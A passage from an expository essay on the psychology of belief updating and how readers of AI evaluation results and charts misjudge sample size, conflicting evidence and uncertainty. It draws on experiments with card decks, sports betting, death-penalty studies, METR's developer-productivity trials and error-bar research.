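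This error differs from the conservatism that Aydogan and colleagues measured. Someone who misses 28% of the evidence from 4,000 tasks still has 2,880 tasks' worth, which is plenty. A non-believer in the law of large numbers never becomes certain, so their prior and the next vivid story always affect their judgment. Benjamin and colleagues give the example of a car buyer who has read about thousands of owners' experiences in a consumer magazine and then hears one stranger's complaint at a party. The complaint should barely matter, even if the buyer counts it a hundred times over, but it can sway someone who never fully believed the magazine's numbers.

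The size of the error is less certain than its direction. In their 2017 experiments, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin again found that people underestimated how close large samples of coin flips come to 50% heads, but they concluded that the bias may be less stable than earlier studies had suggested.

### Strength, weight and the system behind the signal

Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin argued that a single habit produces both sets of findings. People respond first to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and adjust too little for its weight, meaning how much it deserves to count. (This "weight" is a property of the evidence, unlike the updating weight *k*.) In a letter of recommendation, the strength is the letter's warmth and the weight is the writer's credibility. In a sample, the strength is the proportion and the weight is the sample size. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990),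 a report to the US Air Force, describes this work, which appeared in a journal in 1992.

If a coin favours either heads or tails by 3 to 2, four heads in 5 spins and ten heads in 17 are equally good evidence that it favours heads. Heads lead by three in both cases, which makes the probability 77%. But 80% heads looks much more impressive than 59%. In Griffin and Tversky's experiments with random samples, people were too confident when the sample was small and the proportion extreme, and not confident enough when the sample was large and the proportion moderate. Edwards had shown people fairly large samples with moderate proportions, while Tversky and Kahneman had asked about a fairly strong effect in a small group.

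The same habit appeared when people had no numbers to combine. Pairs of students who had never met interviewed each other for five minutes, then predicted how they and their partner would behave in a game where each player could cooperate or betray the other. They were 84% confident in their predictions about themselves and 83% confident in those about their partner, but they were right 81% of the time about themselves and 68% about their partner. A five-minute interview can leave a strong impression, and the students made little allowance for how brief it was.

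*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) extends the argument from samples to change over time. Participants watched a series of coloured balls and judged whether the balls had started coming from a different urn. The researchers told them how likely a switch was at each step and how different the urns were. Participants attended mainly to the balls and gave too little weight to this information about the system, an error Massey and Wu called system neglect. They overreacted when switches were rare and the balls uninformative, and underreacted when switches were common and the balls informative.

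In such a task, the correct answer after the same observation can be very different. Suppose a switch has a 2% chance of happening before the first ball, and the ball that appears is 1.5 times as likely after a switch as before one. The chance that a switch has occurred is then 3%. If the chance of a switch is instead 20% and the ball is nine times as likely after one, the answer is 69%. A person who said 35% both times would be far too high in the first case and far too low in the second.

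### Knowing the direction but not the distance

The most thorough test of a common cause is *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, by the economists Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler. They start from the premise that people often know which way a piece of news should move them but not how far. For example, people may know that a good poll raises a candidate's chances but not by how much. Someone with no idea how far to move would treat all news as moderately strong, and so would overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. Most people have a rough idea. If they know it is rough, they will shade it toward the middle value and make the same two errors to a lesser degree.

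"Strength" means something different here from what it meant to Griffin and Tversky. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, ignoring its sign, so it already takes sample size into account. Worthless evidence has a strength of zero, and the strengths of independent pieces of evidence on the same side add up. In the version of the model that the economists fitted to data, the average perceived strength is:

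$$\text{perceived strength} = A \times S^{\beta}$$

*S* is the true strength. The exponent *β* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how sensitive people are to differences in strength. *β* depends on how noisy their estimates are compared with the range of strengths they expect. With perfect estimates, *A* and *β* are both 1 and people are Bayesian. As *β* falls, reactions to weak and strong evidence become more alike. When *β* is below 1, people react correctly at only one strength, $A^{1/(1-\beta)}$.

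The first of the four settings was an updated version of Edwards's bag experiment. In 2021, 500 people recruited online learned about a green deck and a purple deck with different mixes of spades and diamonds. A computer chose a deck at random and showed them one card from it, and they stated the chance that the card came from each deck. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, numbers chosen to make the arithmetic awkward. The correct answer for the more likely deck ranged from about 50.5% to 95%, depending on the mix. In earlier studies with one such signal, the correct answer had never been below 60%, which helps to explain why conservatism had looked so general.

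The estimates were 0.88 for *A* and 0.76 for *β*. The fitted curve implies these answers:

| Correct answer | Answer implied by the fitted curve | Perceived strength as a multiple of true strength |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% | 2.2 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 72% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.7 |

People overinferred from cards weaker than 64% and underinferred from stronger ones. At 64%, a card is about 1.8 times as likely to come from one deck as from the other. People treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, but the resulting error was small in percentage points, compared with seven points for a strong card. The harm from overreacting to weak evidence builds up when many small pieces of news arrive and each moves people a little too far.

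A follow-up with another 500 people in 2024 varied the prior by adding decks, so that the green deck had a one-in-two, one-in-three or one-in-four chance of being the source. The pattern held, with a turning point of 68%, or a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. In both experiments the effect was stronger in early rounds than in later ones, so practice seems to help. It was also stronger among people who gave erratic answers and, in the first experiment, among those who did badly on a short test of reflective thinking.

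In a less artificial setting, Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chances of winning before and after a player made or missed a shot. The researchers took the correct probabilities from a calculator based on past games. A basket early in a game barely changes a team's chances of winning, while one near the end can change them a lot. Fans reacted to shots in the first quarter about 1.6 times as strongly as they should have, and to shots in the fourth less than two-thirds as strongly. They went from overreacting to underreacting around the third quarter.

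Fans were less sensitive to strength than the card players, with a *β* of 0.41. The estimated turning point for fans was a likelihood ratio of about 1.24, compared with 1.8 and 2.1 for the cards, so no fixed likelihood ratio separates weak evidence from strong. The turning point depends on what people regard as normal for that kind of news, and the theory does little to explain how they decide what is normal.

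The other two settings were real markets for sports bets and for options on the S&P 500 share index. Outsiders cannot know the correct probability at each moment in a market, so the researchers relied on a property of Bayesian beliefs. A person who keeps changing their mind should be learning something and so getting closer to certainty. For a belief with probability *p*, movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). Under Bayesian updating, movement on average equals the fall in uncertainty. A belief that goes from 50% to 53% and back has a movement of 0.0018 but no net fall in uncertainty.

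The betting data covered about 260,000 sporting events. In all five sports, prices moved too much early in games and too little toward the end. Option prices from 1996 to 2018 showed the same pattern, with the switch coming roughly ten days before expiry. This evidence is less direct than the experiments because a price is not any one person's belief, and the researchers had to use the time remaining as a stand-in for the strength of news. Neglecting the prior can also cause excess movement. Still, finding the same pattern in the options market makes it less likely that the experimental result is an artefact of card games.

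Participants in the first experiment reacted less to several cards than to a single card of the same total strength. The reduction was about equal at every level of strength, so sample size had an effect separate from the main pattern. This matters for AI evaluations because a score summarizes many separate observations.

### Where the pattern breaks

The experiments so far mostly asked about a hidden fact, such as which deck a card came from. Asking about the future can reverse the result. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, told participants about firms that were either good or bad. The monthly growth of a good firm's share price averaged 100 and a bad firm's averaged 0, with random variation around both. After seeing one month's growth, participants gave the probability that the firm was good in one part of the experiment and forecast the next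 month's growth in another. With these averages, the two tasks were equivalent, so someone who was 70% sure that a firm was good should have forecast growth of 70.

Participants underreacted in 61% of their answers about the firm's quality and overreacted in 24%. They underreacted in 40% of their growth forecasts and overreacted in 54%. This gap barely changed when the researchers showed participants their own probability answers during the forecast, so difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't explain it.

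People seem to have used different shortcuts for the two questions. In 30% of the answers about quality, they repeated the prior. They did that less often when forecasting. In 20% of forecasts they answered 100 after good news or 0 after bad news, as if they were certain of the firm's type, and in 12% they repeated the figure they had just seen. Fan and colleagues argue that people rely on whichever number most resembles the one they have to produce, and a growth figure resembles a growth forecast more than it resembles a probability.

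A second complication arises when people overlook more than one feature of the evidence. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) model evidence whose strength depends on several features. Neglecting one gives the familiar pattern, but neglecting several can make people too sensitive to a feature they do notice, so they may overreact to both weak and strong evidence. For example, a reader who sees a striking score and overlooks both the number of tasks and the quality of the marking could overreact to a large benchmark as well as a small one. Complexity may also increase overreaction. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Cuimin Ba, Aislinn Bohren and Alex Imas find more overreaction in complex settings and after surprising news, and more underreaction in simple settings and after expected news.

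Insensitivity may not be a mistake. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) prove that a broad class of people who appear to break Bayes' rule are equivalent to Bayesians who are unsure how their information came about. That uncertainty is hard to justify in an experiment that states the contents of each deck, but much easier to justify when reading a benchmark score.

Group averages can also be a poor guide to individual errors. In a laboratory experiment, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, found large differences between individuals, but most biases cancelled out across the group. A capability decision may rest with only a few people, whose errors might not cancel out.

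### What to expect from readers of evaluations

None of these experiments used AI evaluations, and the inference from them is more secure for some kinds of evaluation result than for others.

Suppose 12 novices attempt a laboratory task, six with a model's help and six without. If the trial shows a barely significant benefit, belief in the law of small numbers implies that readers will expect the next such trial to agree, when the chance of that is closer to even. A result showing no benefit may be more dangerous. If the model actually raises the success rate from 20% to 50%, there is still a one-in-five chance that the assisted group will do no better than the unassisted group. A Bayesian who began with even odds between that benefit and no benefit should, after seeing no advantage, still put the chance of a benefit at about 24%. Someone who expects small samples to closely match the true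 success rates would put it near zero.

The card experiments, however, suggest that readers would underreact very slightly, because a result showing no advantage is about 3.2 times as likely if the model doesn't help as if it does, and that ratio is well above the turning points measured with cards. Which prediction is right probably depends on how the reader frames the question. Asking a report's readers to compare two stated success rates resembles the card task, while telling them "no effect was found" encourages them to take the sample at face value.

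The prediction for a 4,000-item benchmark is firmer, because conservatism, neglect of weight, non-belief in the law of large numbers and the card results all point to underreaction. The underreaction should be greatest when the difference is small. Suppose earlier models passed 50% of the items and a new one passes 52%. If the items are independent, that score is about 25 times as likely from a model whose true rate is 52% as from one whose true rate is 50%. Passing 21 of 40 items would be almost no evidence for the same claim. Readers who look mainly at the gap will see about two points in both cases and may dismiss both as noise. Doubts about systematic error could justify some of that caution, as with any large test.

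A single new model on a trend chart is likely to produce overreaction, especially if the reader is forecasting what comes next, because people tend to repeat or extend the latest number. System neglect adds to the problem. If real changes of pace are rare and each point is noisy, one high point should hardly alter the odds that the trend has steepened. However, readers who have to say whether the underlying pace has changed are making an inference rather than a forecast, and many of them may not update at all.

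When evidence of a trend builds up slowly, readers could overreact or underreact depending on whether they see the results one at a time or all together. Suppose 20 results arrive over a year, each 1.1 times as likely if progress has sped up as if it hasn't. Together they should raise a reader's probability that progress has sped up from 50% to 87%. The estimates from the card experiment imply that a reader who updates after every release would reach 95%, because they would give each weak signal too much weight. A reader who waits for the annual summary and treats all 20 results as a single strong signal would reach only 81%.

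## Evidence that conflicts with what a reader believes

Participants in experiments with card decks and imaginary firms have no reason to prefer one answer over another. Readers of AI evaluations often begin with a firm view of what the models can do, and some have a business or a reputation that depends on it. The term "confirmation bias" covers several mistakes these readers can make when a result contradicts their view. They may give the result too little weight, mistake it for support, or accept it as sound but combine it badly with the earlier evidence.

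Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a model is strong, and then sees a test result that is twice as likely from a weak model. Bayes' rule lowers the 80% to 67%. A reader who discounts the evidence by half (an exponent of 0.5 in Grether's equation) falls only to 74%. A reader who misreads the result as equally good evidence that the model is strong rises to 89%.

### Misread signals

In 1999 the economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag modelled a reader who receives a series of noisy signals about which of two claims is true. The reader has a fixed chance of mistaking any signal against the claim they currently favour for support. They otherwise follow Bayes' rule and never notice the mistakes. If 60% of signals point to the truth and the reader favours the false claim, misreading just over one in six of the contrary signals is enough to make most signals seem to support the false claim. More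 data will then tend to make the reader surer of it.

Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, suggest that ambiguity causes the misreading that Rabin and Schrag left unexplained. In their model, people interpret an ambiguous item in favour of whatever they already think more likely, then remember only the interpretation. In one example, two readers start out 75% and 25% sure of a claim and receive the same eight items: three clearly support the claim, one clearly contradicts it, three are ambiguous and one is empty. If a clear item is right two-thirds of the time, Bayesians would ignore the ambiguous items and end at 92% and 57%. The readers in the model end at 99% and 14%.

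Fryer and his co-authors also asked more than 600 people online to read summaries of real research on climate change and the death penalty, and to rate how far each summary supported one side. Participants at opposite extremes of prior belief rated the same summaries 0.8 standard deviations apart. More than half of the participants ended up further from the average belief than they began on at least one topic. Counting a move on either topic raises this share, because if 30% had moved away on each topic independently, for any reason, about 51% would have done so on at least one. The spread of beliefs grew detectably for climate change but not for the death penalty.

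### The death-penalty experiments

The best-known experiment on contrary evidence is by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who in 1979 recruited 48 Stanford students, half firmly for the death penalty and half firmly against it. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study compared murder rates before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a preference for one method could not explain the results.

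Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence about three points better conducted than the other, on a scale from −8 to 8. Opponents rated the other study about two points higher. Lord, Ross and Lepper called this biased assimilation. Kari Edwards (1996) uses the term "prior belief effect" for the general tendency to judge evidence by one's beliefs. Students in both camps also reported that their views had become stronger, which psychologists call attitude polarization.

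Supporters at first moved with the evidence, reporting a shift of 0.7 points against the death penalty when they had seen only a card with the finding of no deterrence. They reported moving 0.7 points in favour only after reading about the study's methods and the criticisms of it. A long evaluation report that is frank about its limitations may also give readers who dislike the result plenty of reasons to dismiss it, although nobody seems to have tested this with AI evaluations.

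Later work supports biased assimilation much better than polarization. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, gave the materials from the 1979 study to 118 people online and found differences in the ratings about as large as the original ones. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial biased assimilation in a set of four studies. But the original evidence for polarization came from students' own reports of how their attitudes had changed, and there was no comparison group because every student had read the same mixed evidence. Guess and Coppock note in their online appendix that no replication has found polarization when researchers measured attitudes before and after. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent.

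In their main experiment on the death penalty, Guess and Coppock randomly assigned 686 people (the corrected count in their *Errata*) to read two studies in favour of deterrence, two against, or some mixture. People who read two favourable studies ended about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence than people who read two unfavourable ones. The difference was almost the same for supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Across this and two other experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information.

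*Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2025) tested for polarization where theory predicts it is most likely. Participants named the political issues that mattered most to them, and a language model wrote arguments against their positions on those issues. Polarization appeared only when the arguments were vitriolic. A reader who dislikes an evaluation result will therefore probably rate the test harshly but still move somewhat toward the result, unless it is presented in insulting language.

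### Two studies that disagree

A reader with no stake in the answer can still combine conflicting evidence badly. In *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating*, Agranov and Reshidi (2024) asked 1,202 people to estimate the chance that a project would succeed. In one version, success and failure were initially equally likely. Participants received one signal of failure that was 85% accurate and one signal of success that was 80% accurate. The correct estimate was a 41% chance of success, and participants who saw both signals together gave 42% on average.

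When the same information arrived in stages, the answers were much worse:

| How the information arrived | Average answer (correct: 41%) |
|---|---|
| Both signals together | 42% |
| 85% signal first, then 80% signal | 61% |
| 80% signal first, then 85% signal | 32% |
| Known 85% failure rate, then 80% signal | 64% |

Participants gave too much weight to the latest signal, even when it contradicted what they already knew, which is the opposite of confirmation bias. Showing both signals together did not always correct this. With signals that were right 95% and 85% of the time, the correct answer was 23%, but participants who saw both at once averaged 33%. They did not fully account for the weaker signal being wrong three times as often. Putting two conflicting evaluations side by side in a report could therefore help most when they are about equally reliable.

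People can also give conflicting charts unequal weight. Mantri, Subramonyam and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Viewers Synthesize Conflicting Information from Data Visualizations?*, showed 1,166 people two line charts, one after the other, from equally reputable institutions. Participants then drew the line they thought best described the relationship. If the charts deserve equal trust and the viewer has no other information, the best line is halfway between them. When one line rose and the other fell, participants gave the rising line 56% of the weight if the charts had no context and 69% if they related public spending to quality of life. The more the charts differed, the further the answers moved from the average and toward the steeper line.

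Part of this tilt may be reasonable, because most people in the public-spending version had expected a mildly positive relationship, and a Bayesian would take that expectation into account. Moving toward the steeper line simply because the disagreement is larger is harder to justify. The order of the charts made no difference, although the order of Agranov and Reshidi's signals did, perhaps because the chart viewers gave a combined answer only once, at the end.

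### When distrust is correct

A reader who doubts a source should give it less weight, for the same reason that systematic error lowers *k*. A surprising result should also lower the reader's opinion of the source. Suppose that three readers each think there is an 80% chance that an evaluator is reliable. A reliable evaluator is right 90% of the time about whether a model has a certain dangerous ability, and an unreliable one might as well toss a coin. The evaluator now reports that the model has the ability. Bayes' rule gives these results:

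| Belief that the model has the ability, before | Belief after | Belief that the evaluator is reliable, after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 53% |
| 50% | 82% | 80% |
| 95% | 99% | 87% |

All three readers reasoned correctly from the same report, yet the sceptic now trusts the evaluator much less and the believer trusts it more. Study ratings that follow the raters' beliefs, as in the death-penalty experiments, are therefore weak evidence of irrationality.

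The sceptic still moves toward the report. The worst possibility this sceptic considers is that the report is meaningless, which cannot justify moving away from it. A reader who thinks the evaluator tends to report the opposite of the truth could rightly move away. Fryer and his co-authors concede in a footnote that no experiment can fully reject Bayesian updating, since a rich enough set of prior beliefs can explain any response.

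Distrust does become an error when readers count their prior twice. The sceptic's 53% trust in the evaluator already reflects how surprising the report was. If the sceptic returns to the original 5% and updates on the report again, now assuming a 53% chance that the evaluator is reliable, the result is 11% instead of the correct 19%. Readers can avoid this by judging a test's methods before they see its result.

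### When a prior of 10% meets a score of 60%

The simple Bayesian calculation can itself mislead when the evidence conflicts severely with what a reader believes. Suppose a reader expects a model to complete 10% of a set of tasks, with an SD of 5 points, and an evaluation then gives 60%, also with an SD of 5 points. The variances are equal, so *k* is 0.5 and the posterior mean is 35%, with an SD of 5/√2, or about 3.5 points.

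According to this posterior, the true rate is almost certainly between 28% and 42%. But 35% is five SDs from both the prior mean and the score, so each nearly rules it out. The reader also becomes more certain after a surprising score, because in the normal model the posterior SD does not depend on how far apart the prior and the data are.

If the prior and the evaluation were both sound, a gap of 50 points would occur less than once in 100 billion cases, so it is much more likely that one of them is wrong. Suppose the reader had allowed a 5% chance that earlier models did not help predict this one's true rate, so that any rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. Suppose there was also a 5% chance that the evaluation was broken and could have produced any score. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior with two peaks, one near 10% and one near 60%, each holding about 49% of the probability. The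 mean is still about 35%, but the SD is now about 26 points, and the chance that the true rate is between 28% and 42% is less than 0.5%.

The probability that the true rate exceeds a 50% capability threshold is about 1 in 90,000 under the simple model and 49% under the model that allows for mistakes. An experimenter who used the simple model as the benchmark would wrongly call a reader who allowed for mistakes badly underconfident, and a chart of the simple posterior would be misleading in the same way.

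The posterior mean also depends heavily on how much the reader doubted each source beforehand. It is about 18% if the reader saw a 10% chance that the evaluation was broken and a 2% chance that the prior was useless, and about 52% if those chances are swapped. Two sensible readers could easily differ by that much, and they would learn more from checking whether the evaluation was broken than from refining the calculation.

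### Experienced developers and rising benchmarks

In July 2025, a trial by METR contradicted what most people expected from AI programming tools. Benchmark scores were rising quickly, and earlier experiments had found speed-ups of 21% and 56% on set programming tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI.

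| | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

The developers moved only 4 of the 43 points between their forecast and the measured result, which looks like a *k* of 0.09. But they were judging from their own experience, not responding to a published figure. That experience was a small and noisy sample of about 15 tasks each, of varying length, some done with AI and some without. They predicted how long individual tasks would take fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, so they struggled specifically to judge the effect of AI. Some developers found working with AI easier, which is an ambiguous signal of the kind Fryer and his co-authors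 describe, because someone who expects to be faster could easily mistake ease for speed.

How far an outside reader should update depends on the question. A reader might have shared the machine-learning experts' forecast of −38%, with an SD of 15 points. The trial's interval implies an SD of about 9 points, so for experienced developers on large, familiar projects, *k* is about 0.72 and the reader's estimate should move to roughly +3%. For programming in general, if the same reader thinks that effects differ between settings with an SD of 20 points, *k* falls to 0.32 and the estimate should be about −20%. It would have been wrong either to conclude that AI slows programmers down everywhere or to ignore the trial.

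There were good reasons to expect differences between settings. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, whereas benchmark tasks are usually self-contained and a program marks them. Becker and his co-authors examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the projects and the projects' size. They also had early evidence that AI agents could often write the core of a solution but left out tests or documentation. Such an agent could do well on a benchmark and still slow down an experienced developer.

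METR faced this conflict too, because its own work had shown AI systems completing longer and longer tasks. In an essay on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) says it considered emphasising the developers' overestimates, which it thought were the more robust finding. It instead put the slowdown in the chart's title because it trusted the measurement and worried that its own views might distort the presentation.

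The follow-up was harder to interpret. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Taken at face value, the change from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less in the second is about 2.4 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, although the second figure covers only some of the original group.

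By then, however, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR therefore thinks the experiment probably understates the speed-up, and calls the data "very weak evidence" about how much the speed-up had grown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the results and found a speed-up of about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, compared with about 6% overall in METR's data. The higher figure depends on assumptions the analyst deliberately chose to favour large speed-ups.

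A reader whose estimate had moved to +3% after the first trial should probably have moved it back toward a speed-up for the newer tools, with a wide range around the new estimate. Asking developers directly would not have narrowed that range much. METR (2026) ran a survey on speed and value in the spring and described surveys as useful but flawed, because respondents have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

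## How people read uncertainty in charts

Evaluators usually put their main results in a chart, as METR did with the slowdown in its first programming trial. Sometimes the chart causes readers to misjudge the uncertainty. In other cases, they would have made the same mistake with the numbers alone. Redesigning the chart should remove the first kind of error but may do little about the second.

Researchers can separate these causes by giving people the same facts in another form, such as a sentence or a different kind of chart. Many experiments on charts leave out that comparison.

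### What each chart shows

Suppose a model passes 20 of 40 tasks. These are common ways to draw the sampling error:

| Chart | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Error bar of one standard error | A line from 42% to 58% |
| Error bar for a 95% confidence interval | A line from 35% to 65% |
| Shaded interval | A band over the chosen range, usually along a trend line |
| Hypothetical outcome plot | A mark that jumps a few times a second and lands between 42% and 58% about two-thirds of the time |
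| Quantile dotplot | 20 dots, each worth 5% of the probability, with two of them above 60% |

The length of an error bar depends on what it represents. *Error bars in experimental biology* (Cumming, Fidler and Vaux) separates descriptive bars, which show the spread of the data, from inferential bars, which help readers compare averages. A larger sample shortens inferential bars but leaves standard deviation bars, which are descriptive, about the same length. Authors often don't say which kind they used. *Error Bars Considered Harmful* (Correll and Gleicher, 2014) found 46 papers at a data-visualization conference that plotted averages. The error bars had no label in 22 of them, and the labels in the other 24 named six different quantities.

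Error bars and evenly shaded bands also don't show that values near the middle of the range are more likely than values near its ends. Under a normal curve, the middle half of a 95% interval holds about 67% of the probability and the outer half about 28%. Gradient plots show this difference by fading toward the edges, and violin plots show it by getting narrower.

Hypothetical outcome plots and quantile dotplots let readers estimate probabilities by counting. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) tested animations in which each frame shows one random draw from the distribution. A viewer can judge how often one model would beat another by watching how often the first model's mark is higher. In a quantile dotplot, readers count dots in a still image. If two of 20 dots lie above a threshold, the chance of exceeding it is about 10%.

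### Misreadings without a chart

People misread confidence intervals even when there is no chart. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, told psychology researchers and students that a professor had reported a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for an average. Participants then judged whether each of six statements about the interval was true. All six were false, but the 442 first-year students, who had not yet studied statistical inference, accepted 3.5 on average, and so did the researchers. Researchers with more experience of statistics did no better.

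Someone guessing would accept three of the six statements on average, and would reject all six one time in 64. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that researchers don't know what an interval means than that they share a particular false belief about it. The psychologists Miller and Ulrich objected that respondents may have understood the statements differently than the survey's designers did. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues defended the original conclusion in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015).

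One of the false statements was that the true average had a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4, and 59% of the researchers accepted it. This mistake matters when the reader already has a view. Suppose a reader expects a pass rate of 20%, with a prior equivalent to 20 tasks, and then sees 20 passes in 40 tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 65%, but a reader who takes the prior into account should give it only about an 80% chance of containing the true rate.

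Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, invited researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine journals to a website. There, 473 of them moved two averages with error bars on a chart until the difference looked just statistically significant. Many were badly mistaken about where that point lay. They did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard errors, or recognize that it matters whether the two averages come from the same people.

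If two models each attempt a separate set of 400 tasks and score 50% and 57%, the difference is just statistically significant. Their 95% confidence intervals still overlap (45% to 55% and 52% to 62%), while bars of one standard error would leave a clear gap. A reader who expects bars to touch just as a difference becomes significant would be too cautious with the confidence intervals and too hasty with the standard-error bars.

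If both models attempt the same 400 tasks, as they usually would on a benchmark, and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the difference is 2.8 standard errors instead of 2.0, although the error bars look the same. Belia and her co-authors had no version of the task without a chart, so they can't tell how much of the confusion came from the chart.

### What a bar adds

The clearest evidence that a chart itself can cause errors comes from bar graphs. In *Biasing and debiasing health decisions with bar graphs*, Okan, Garcia-Retamero and colleagues (2018) asked 458 students to imagine that their blood glucose had been ideal at the start of a week and that 30 later tests showed an average change of zero. One group read only the numbers. The others read the same numbers above a graph with a bar that either rose from the bottom of the chart to zero or hung from the top down to zero.

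The numbers gave students no reason to prefer raising or lowering glucose. Compared with the text-only group, students who saw a rising bar leaned 0.38 standard deviations further toward a treatment that would raise glucose, and those who saw a hanging bar leaned 0.52 standard deviations further toward one that would lower it. The average preferences were mild, at about 3 and 8 points on a slider from −50 to 50. Error bars did not reliably reduce the effect.

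People tend to think that values inside a chart's bar are more likely than values equally far from the average but outside it, which psychologists call within-the-bar bias. Correll and Gleicher found that the bias also affects judgments about what a sample implies. They showed 96 people a poll, a snowfall forecast or a fund's predicted payout, with its margin of error and a red dot for a possible outcome. People who saw bar charts thought dots below the estimate were more likely than dots the same distance above it. People who saw the same numbers as box, violin or gradient plots did not.

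In another experiment, Correll and Gleicher moved information from the chart into the text. The bias persisted when they moved only the possible outcome. When they also moved the margin of error, the bias disappeared, but people's judgments became less accurate overall. Replacing the bars with a symmetrical chart therefore works better than moving the numbers into a caption.

If the bias carries over to AI evaluations, which these experiments didn't test, it would be most harmful near a capability threshold. When a bar ends at 45% and the threshold is 50%, all the values above the threshold are outside the bar, so the reader would tend to underestimate the chance that the true rate is that high.

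Some people misread even the average on a bar chart. In *The Paradox of Certainty*, Wang, Kerns and colleagues (2025) asked 221 students to mark the average on several kinds of chart. The researchers told them that the top of each bar was the average, and had excluded anyone who couldn't calculate one. About a third of participants still put the average somewhere else, most often near the middle of the bar. They were more accurate with a cloud of raw data points, where they had to estimate the average by eye.

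The students in the middle-of-the-bar group apparently read the top of the bar as the upper limit of the data, an error that Kerns and Wilmer described in 2021. A minority making this mistake could bias the average answer even if everyone else read the chart correctly. However, Reimann's *Perception of means in bar charts* reports the bias without the error, so the mistake probably doesn't fully explain the bias.

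### The average and the single case

A chart can also mislead when its error bars are accurate but show a different quantity from the one the reader needs. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020), 2,351 people imagined competing to slide a boulder the furthest across ice for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Single slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would beat the standard one only 57% of the time.

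Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, calculated from 1,000 slides of each boulder. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover 95% of individual slides. Both charts used the same data, but the prediction intervals were about 32 times as long (the square root of 1,000), so the vertical axis covered a wider range to fit them.

| | Confidence intervals | Prediction intervals | Correct answer |
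|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Price people would pay | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |
| Price, when the caption gave both intervals | 72 | 54 | 17.5 |

(The correct price is for someone who cares only about average winnings.)

Both groups in the last row had the same information, so the gap between them comes from the chart. With the caption, the gap in price fell from 30 to 18, and the gap in the estimated chance of winning fell from 1.29 standard deviations to 0.40. People who saw prediction intervals still overestimated the special boulder, so part of the error doesn't depend on the choice of interval.

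A second experiment with 2,400 people added two more charts. Drawing the confidence intervals on the longer axis lowered the price people would pay from 88 to 70. The price fell to 52 with prediction intervals and to 49 with an animated hypothetical outcome plot of single slides. In a version where the special boulder had a 76% chance of winning, people who saw prediction intervals or the animation raised their estimates by 10 points. Those who saw the ordinary confidence intervals raised theirs by only 3, partly because many of them had already answered close to 100%.

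Confidence intervals would have suited a question about which boulder slides further on average. The same distinction between averages and single outcomes applies to benchmarks. If two models score 50% and 54% on 4,000 separate tasks each, their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap and the second model is almost certainly better overall. But if their results are independent, the second model will succeed where the first fails on 27% of tasks, and the first will succeed where the second fails on 23%. A manager choosing a model for a single important job could easily read too much into the gap between the intervals. METR's 19% slowdown was also an average, and the effect on a single task could fall far outside its confidence interval.

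### From 158 people to 750,000

None of these experiments measured what people believed beforehand. Kim, Walls and colleagues (2019) did ask about prior beliefs in *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization*, and compared the answers with the Bayesian benchmark in three studies.

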